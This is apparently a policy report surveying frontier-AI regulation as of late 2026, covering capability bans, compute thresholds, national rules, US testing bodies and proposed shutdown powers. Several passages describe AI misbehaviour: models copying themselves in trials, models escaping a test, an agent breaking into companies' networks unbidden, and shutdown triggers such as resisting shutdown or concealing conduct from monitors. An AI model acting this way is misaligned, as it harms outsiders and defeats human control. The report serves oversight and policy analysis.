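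The broader wording matters because software can do damage well before anyone decides to launch. If an AI system misread radar data as incoming missiles, a president with full control of the decision could still base it on false information. The Lima statement does not clearly rule out using AI in this way. It also includes no inspections, and a later government could abandon it without breaking a treaty. Its value is that the two countries publicly agreed to a limit that neither has an obvious interest in crossing.

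China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion or promotes terrorism. They regulate what services offered to the public may produce, exempt research that is not offered to the public, and do not prohibit any level of capability. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has no list of prohibited practices. It sets safety duties for very large models and extra requirements for high-impact uses.

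In the United States, Texas has come closest to a list of bans like the EU's. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bars people from developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, and bars government bodies from social scoring. The intent requirement limits the law's use against catastrophe, because the law would not cover a developer who carelessly releases a dangerous model or an AI agent that does harm nobody wanted.

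American legislators have twice tried to go further. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the first version of its RAISE Act in 2025, but the rewritten law relies on disclosure and reporting instead. A cap on recursive self-improvement in California is still a proposal. Neither the EU nor any of these jurisdictions forbids a company to build a model because of what it might be able to do.

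### Proposals to ban capabilities

Two public appeals in the autumn of 2025 called for bans of that kind. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed at the launch. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and some employees of leading AI companies.

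The signatories did not agree on a list of red lines, but the organisers suggested examples. Some would ban particular uses of AI, such as giving it control over nuclear launches. Others would ban systems with particular abilities, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. Leaving the list open made it easier to gather support, but left the hardest negotiations to governments. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and treaties with enforcement usually take years to negotiate.

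The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published the shorter and more drastic Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed this too, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

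The breadth of that support shows that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, which few technology issues do. It is weaker evidence of agreement on the policy, since people can endorse the same sentence while meaning quite different things by "development" or "consensus".

### Can a law define a capability before it exists?

Supporters of such bans can cite the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed before any army had used them widely. It banned only weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, so governments did not need to specify every future laser. A ban on AI built to make biological weapons could work the same way, but it would miss the general-purpose models that worry officials, because developers build those models for other purposes.

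The nudification ban suggests a way around this. Its second case depends on what people can foreseeably get out of a system, whatever the developer intended. Lawmakers could copy the wording and forbid the sale of any model that reliably gives expert help with a pathogen unless the developer has adequate safeguards. Compliance would be harder to check, however. An inspector can test an image generator in minutes, but nobody can responsibly carry out the full test for help with a pathogen, so inspectors would have to rely on indirect measures, such as exam questions or supervised laboratory work with harmless organisms. The standard of proof would also have to be higher, because a single successful request for a pathogen might be enough for a disaster, whereas safeguards that stop 99.9% of abusive images would do a great deal of good.

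Definitions that look precise can also cover the wrong systems. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The researchers had given the models suitable tools and instructions and ran them on computers the researchers controlled. A ban on systems that can copy themselves, read literally, would have covered both models, although copying files is much easier than surviving on the internet while people try to remove the copies. A definition that required survival would be closer to the real danger, but testing for it safely would be much harder.

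OpenAI tried to define recursive self-improvement measurably in the April 2025 version of its safety framework. One indicator was a model that produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and kept this up for several months. This answers the objection that such a capability is too vague to define. But the indicator would give a regulator little warning, because the process that the law was meant to prevent would already have been running for those months. The framework also included an indicator that would appear earlier but is harder to measure, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

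Superintelligence is the most difficult case. Opponents of a ban argue that scientists cannot reach a consensus on the safety of a system that nobody has built, so a temporary prohibition would become permanent. Supporters reply that developers should have to show their systems are safe before the public is exposed, as makers of new drugs and nuclear reactors must. The comparison is only partly convincing. Drug companies run trials on small groups first, and reactor designers rely on well-understood physics. AI researchers can study weaker models, but they do not know how far the results would apply to much stronger ones.

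A workable ban would therefore have to use a substitute that regulators can check in advance, such as the amount of computation used in training or the length of the tasks that a model completes unaided. Regulators would have to revise the limit regularly, because improved training methods achieve the same performance with less computation. They would also have to set it well below the feared capability, since developers often discover new abilities after release, when users connect a model to better tools. A wider margin would block more systems that are harmless and useful. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 50% will accept that loss more readily than someone who thinks the danger is speculative.

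## What must developers of the most capable models do?

In most countries with rules on frontier models, developers test their own models and decide whether to release them. Governments mainly require developers to assess the risks, write down how they will manage them, and share some of the results with officials or the public. China comes closest to requiring permission before release, but its checks mostly cover what a chatbot may say. Britain and the US federal government ask developers to volunteer their models for testing.

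| Jurisdiction | Models or developers covered | Before release | After release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect it from theft | Keep assessing risks; report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
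| California | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Follow the framework; report incidents; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Much the same, with a new state office to oversee developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
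| South Korea | Models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet tests of how advanced and risky they are | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Monitor for incidents; send results to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order |
| China | Public services that could influence opinion, whatever their size | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Remove illegal content and correct the model | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
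| Britain | None by law | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing | None |
| US federal government | Models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | None specified | None |

### Compute thresholds

Most of these laws identify frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law's duties apply. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do.

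For a standard language model, the estimate is simple:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size.

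Such a model is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but reaches only 36% of the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and South Korea chose. To cross the higher threshold without making the model larger, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure 18 times too high. Training after the main run also counts. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model spent another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model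 improves by trial and error, the total would pass 10^26. Computation that customers use to run the finished model does not count, although giving a model longer to work on a problem can make it considerably more capable.

The higher threshold already looks out of date. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If California counts operations as Kaplan did, those models are not "frontier models" under its law, however well they can hack. If Anthropic had trained even one larger model, it would still have to publish a safety framework, but not a report on each smaller model. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods could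 choose not to.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high. Outsiders evidently cannot measure it well, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's own figures or demand its records.

Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and in the third year it would fall below the EU's threshold too. As a partial remedy, the European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

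### The EU's systemic-risk rules

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer has four main duties: to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Releasing the parameters openly does not exempt a developer from these duties.

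The AI Act states the duties in a few lines, and the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. A developer that signs the chapter first writes a framework that sets out levels of risk and which of them it would accept. For each model, it then identifies how harm might occur, tests for the relevant abilities, estimates the risk and compares the result with its framework, leaving a margin for error. It must cover four risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, or hold the model back.

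The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a report, normally by the time it releases the model, and updates the report as the model or the evidence changes. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show its compliance in another way.

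The code's main weakness is that each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while both following their frameworks. The AI Office can challenge a framework that is too lax. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, require the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. But it does not approve models in advance, so a developer can release one before officials have finished reading the report. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

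### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, when it would act on the results, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and whether it uses outside assessors. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new frontier model. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who warn the authorities about a serious danger.

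The law requires a company to follow its own framework but does not specify how safe a model must be. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since they can be fined for falling short of what they promise. Publication counteracts this somewhat, because journalists, customers and rival companies can see whose framework is thin. The fines probably matter less than this scrutiny. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue risks $1 million for a violation in California, but up to $600 million in Europe.

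SB 53 is more useful than the European rules in one respect. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The state could learn from these summaries that a company was running a very capable unreleased model, but a quarterly summary would hardly have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, which took one weekend.

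New York's amended RAISE Act copies most of this, including the definitions. It adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, though with different deadlines, and neither requires an outside audit.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been less strict in practice than its text suggests. It requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout each model's life and send the results to the science ministry. But these duties apply only to models that meet every criterion in the government's decree, and officials did not expect any existing model to qualify when the law took effect in January 2026. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. After that, the maximum fine will be about $20,000, and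 only companies that disobey an order to correct a violation will face it.

Chinese developers face a more demanding process. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a company must assess the service's security and file the results with the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator can delay or refuse the launch. A national technical standard sets the pass marks. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

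The standard mainly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, for which a 95% refusal rate may be tolerable. That rate would be far too low for requests for help with a pathogen. If a model refused each request independently 95% of the time, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. China's voluntary AI safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control, so officials are aware of those dangers, but the filing process tests for them poorly.

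### Early access for the US government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He replaced it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

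The new order uses hacking ability instead of compute to decide which models it covers. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's civilian cyber security agency to develop classified tests, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Testing for hacking ability avoids the problem evident in Kaplan's figures, since a small, efficient model that hacks well would qualify. But because only hacking counts, a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered.

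A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If the model is covered, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, and the public may get the model later than they do. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered three would also be within the terms of the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

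The order also does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. It creates no power to delay a release, and it rules out using this part to require a licence or approval for new models. The government can warn the company and help likely victims prepare. This may help a good deal when the danger is a batch of software flaws that technicians can fix in a few weeks, but it is much less useful against a model that might escape its developer's control, because the developer is free to ignore the warning.

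The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. It also questions how voluntary the scheme will feel, since the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may cooperate because they expect worse treatment if they refuse. That could make the scheme more effective than its voluntary terms suggest, but its effect would then depend on who is in office.

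Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which companies have joined, how many models officials have reviewed or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

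There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published questions and attackers could learn what the government fears. Secrecy about the rules is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists, which advises on science policy, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The group wants federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to act as independent assessors. It also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners, since a hospital or bank currently cannot tell whether it would qualify.

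The proposal would use up some of the already short window. The research centres have the advantage of taking no money from the developers they would assess. But several of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI industry than of the agency whose work they were checking. The NSA has a further conflict of interest, because it judges how dangerous a model is and may also be eager to use it. In a memorandum of 5 June, three days after the order, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to give their own staff access to the most advanced models.

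### The September order and accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed two easily confused documents about AI. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) is an executive order, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement with technology companies.

The order is about vocabulary. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it replaces the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. In American government documents, "Super Intelligence" can now refer to an ordinary chatbot as well as to the hypothetical systems that campaigners want to ban. Readers will have to check which meaning applies, particularly in any future negotiation over limits on superintelligence. The order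 cannot change the definitions of AI that Congress has written into statutes.

The accord contains the commitments. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text has four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
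2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives reports from the auditors.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement to manage financial risk. It is sensible in principle, because the people who build a model have strong reasons to think well of it. On paper, the accord is also stricter than the California and New York laws in one way, since neither law requires an outside audit. Its controls are meant to apply during training as well as after release.

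But the pact creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The six companies do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop large models, or any Chinese developer. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but by early November the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their commitments.

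California could enforce part of the accord by accident. If a company writes the four layers into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must follow them or risk a fine. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise leaving them out. Comparing the frameworks that companies publish in 2027 with the accord would be a fair test of how serious the companies were about it.

### The testing bodies

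All of these rules work better if someone other than the developer can test a model competently. Britain's AISI is the best-resourced body of this kind. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and has tested several leading models before their release. Its tests can lead to improvements. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts got past the safeguards against biological misuse in both, but they needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

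AISI has no legal right to any of this access. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised, also voluntarily, to set limits on the risk they would accept and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep within those limits. A company that disliked AISI's findings could stop sending it models, or send them too late for the results to matter. AISI therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. It is also part of a government department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Its record in 2026 is still reassuring, because it published an account of its own agents' attack on outsiders and its directors sent the prime minister a blunt letter in November.

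Unlike AISI, the EU's AI Office can compel access to models, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous ones. But in 2025 it had only about 125 staff for all its work, which includes promoting AI as well as regulating it. It also has far less experience than AISI of testing frontier models, and it is part of the European Commission, whose political leaders want European AI companies to succeed.

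The American body, part of the Commerce Department, is the weakest of the three, although most of the leading developers are American. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the centre's parent agency access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the centre.

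CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

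Its staff may also be becoming less independent of the president. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the president's science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

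These accounts are consistent with each other, but they rest on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed a favoured company. Others argue that a tiny, leaderless centre needs powerful allies, and that moving closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen. Kratsios and Cairncross also hold two of the posts that the NSA must consult about its classified threshold. If the reports are right, the same two men have a say in both of the federal government's main channels for testing frontier models.

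An informal arrangement is especially hard to check because no public document sets out who may see a test result first or who may change it. The centre could answer much of the criticism by publishing its results again, with a named scientist responsible for each report. ABC News draws a comparison with car safety. Government researchers crash-test cars themselves and publish the data, so buyers do not have to trust the manufacturer or the president.

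## Who can order a dangerous AI system to be shut down?

The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market, and China can suspend a chatbot service that breaks its rules. The United States and Britain have no shutdown law for AI, so their officials would have to stretch powers meant for export control, telecommunications or civil emergencies. Several bills proposed in Congress since July 2026 would create a shutdown order, a binding government instruction to slow, restrict or switch off an AI system, but none has become law.

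### Powers in force

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply risks the same maximum fine under Article 101 as for breaching its other duties. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. Before making a request, it can discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding promises instead. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in an emergency. The developer can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but this doesn't automatically suspend it.

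National authorities have a similar power under Article 79 over products built on a model, such as a medical chatbot. Both powers stop at the EU's borders, so the Commission can keep a model off the European market but can't shut down servers in Texas that serve American customers.

The US government has already forced models offline without a shutdown law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models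 for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Export controls are an awkward tool for shutting down a dangerous AI system. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4801–4852) lets officials decide which technology may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. It wasn't designed to deal with dangerous models inside the United States, and section 4821 exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review. A company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. LawAI, a legal research group, called the June response heavy-handed and its legal basis "potentially legally questionable", and objected that the company had no due process. It wanted Congress to fix the problem as soon as possible.

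Two older US laws might also apply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1701–1702) lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but only to meet a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, so it would suit a Chinese model better than an American one. Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether those facilities include parts of the internet.

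In Britain, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can ban specified activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property (section 22), so ministers could probably use them to close a data centre. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven unless Parliament approves them. Ministers did not use these powers even during COVID-19, so nobody knows how quickly they could draft a workable order about AI.

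Some MPs wanted more specific powers. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The text is in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, the powers could be used in response to a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

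China's rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious (Article 21). Under what was originally Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, authorities can also restrict network communications in a particular area during a major threat to public security, with the State Council's approval. Chinese officials can therefore order a shutdown more directly than American ones. But the suspension rule covers services offered to the public, not a model that a company runs only for itself. Cutting off a region's internet would also hamper hospitals and emergency services.

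### The proposals

The table sets out six proposals. The FRONTIER Act row follows the bill's July text, which one of its sponsors has since revised.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Systems covered | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | An incident has occurred: loss of control, resistance to shutdown, concealment from monitors, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days; the order stays in force meanwhile | Up to $20 million a day |
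| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including unreleased ones | Hearing at the department; courts can usually review only a final order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |
| Senate draft (September) | The government; official not reported | The government judges a model unsafe | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Federal court | Not reported |
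| Anthropic's draft (October) | A judge in Washington, in a process run through the Commerce Department | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | Frontier models | A judge rules before any halt | Not reported |
| California's recommendations (18 November) | A state authority, which a new law would have to name | An imminent catastrophe, without a precise test | Frontier models | For a new law to settle | For a new law to settle |
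| SAFE AI Act (outline 19 November, draft text 2 December) | Commerce Secretary | A "serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | Frontier models | Sponsors promise due process | Civil penalties |

The two July bills are the most detailed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary order them to use those means. CISA, the country's civilian cyber security agency, would write the detailed rules.

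The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary order a dangerous AI model shut down in two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger left no time for one. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding with facts and reasons, and each renewal would require a new finding. An order could instead ban only one feature or one group of users. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output.

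The Senate draft is the vaguest of the federal proposals. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) names Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar as participants in the talks. By mid-September, they had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill sets a high bar for stopping a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington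 block?* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies".

California's recommendations include emergency powers and baseline safety standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Several leading developers are based in California, so a state order could have national effects, but Congress could override it. The Senate draft would displace state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would displace some.

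### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could adopt stricter rules.

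The shutdown power is only a small part of the legislation described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

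To address recursive self-improvement, the draft would also let the government's testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, limit the computing and other inputs used to develop them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The centre is small and has no leader, so this would be a great deal of responsibility for it.

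The emergency power would take effect almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would not take effect for another 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could order a halt but would not have the embedded evaluators whose findings would normally justify one.

Two rival bills have a similar structure. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, has not formally joined it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

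### A hosted model that attacks on its own

Suppose a company runs a frontier model on its own servers and sells access to it. A medical supplier discovers that an agent using the model has broken into its network and those of four other firms, though nobody told the agent to do so. Nobody has been hurt, and the damage so far is $5 million. The company could stop the model within minutes. Most companies probably would, so a shutdown order matters mainly if this one hesitates, disputes the evidence or has too much revenue at stake.

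The Kill Switch Act fits this case best because its definition of loss of control includes a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and does not require a minimum number of deaths. The Secretary could issue an order on Monday after consulting two other officials, without first giving the company a hearing. The company would have to obey "as soon as practicable" even if it appealed.

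The bill has a gap, however, because it covers only conduct outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only companies that offer the technology to others. If the agent had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July, the company could argue that the exemption applied, particularly if the model was unreleased. The Secretary could reply that a stranger's server is not part of a controlled test. The sponsors probably didn't have such a case in mind, since their text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the hack. They could close the gap by specifying that a test ends when a system reaches computers whose owners have not agreed to take part.

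The FRONTIER Act clearly covers internal use, and the Secretary could also issue a provisional order on Monday. To do so, the Secretary would have to conclude that the attacks created a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which five break-ins and $5 million in damage would not establish on their own. The Secretary could plausibly reach that conclusion if the agent was moving from the supplier into hospital networks, but would struggle to if it was only reading the supplier's invoices.

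Anthropic's draft would require a similar conclusion and then a judge's decision. The 72-hour limit starts when the evaluators finish their assessment, so a week could pass before the case reached court. A judge can act within hours on an urgent request, but only if someone has prepared the evidence.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could act quickly if the attacks posed a serious and immediate danger, which seems likely for an agent that is still breaking into new networks. The Senate draft might not help, because it reportedly grants the power to block a model's release, and this model is already on sale. California's recommendations would not authorize any action until legislators turned them into law.

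Under current powers, the European Commission could seek an urgent restriction on the model's availability in Europe, but an agent on an American server could still attack a hospital in Lyon. The US Commerce Department could repeat its June action and hope that the company again suspended the model for everybody. That would cut off customers, but it might not stop an agent that the company's own researchers had started.

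### What a shutdown involves

A hosted model's parameters are stored on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. An agent usually consists of the model and an ordinary program that sends the model requests, carries out the actions in its replies (such as running a command), and sends back the results. The agent cannot choose its next step without another reply from the model.

The least disruptive way to stop one agent is to cancel the account or digital key it uses, which doesn't affect other customers. This fails if engineers don't know which account is responsible, or if the agent has stolen other people's keys. The next step is to stop inference, the computation that produces the model's replies, on every server that runs the model. Engineers must also stop the copies that cloud companies host and those that the developer's staff use internally.

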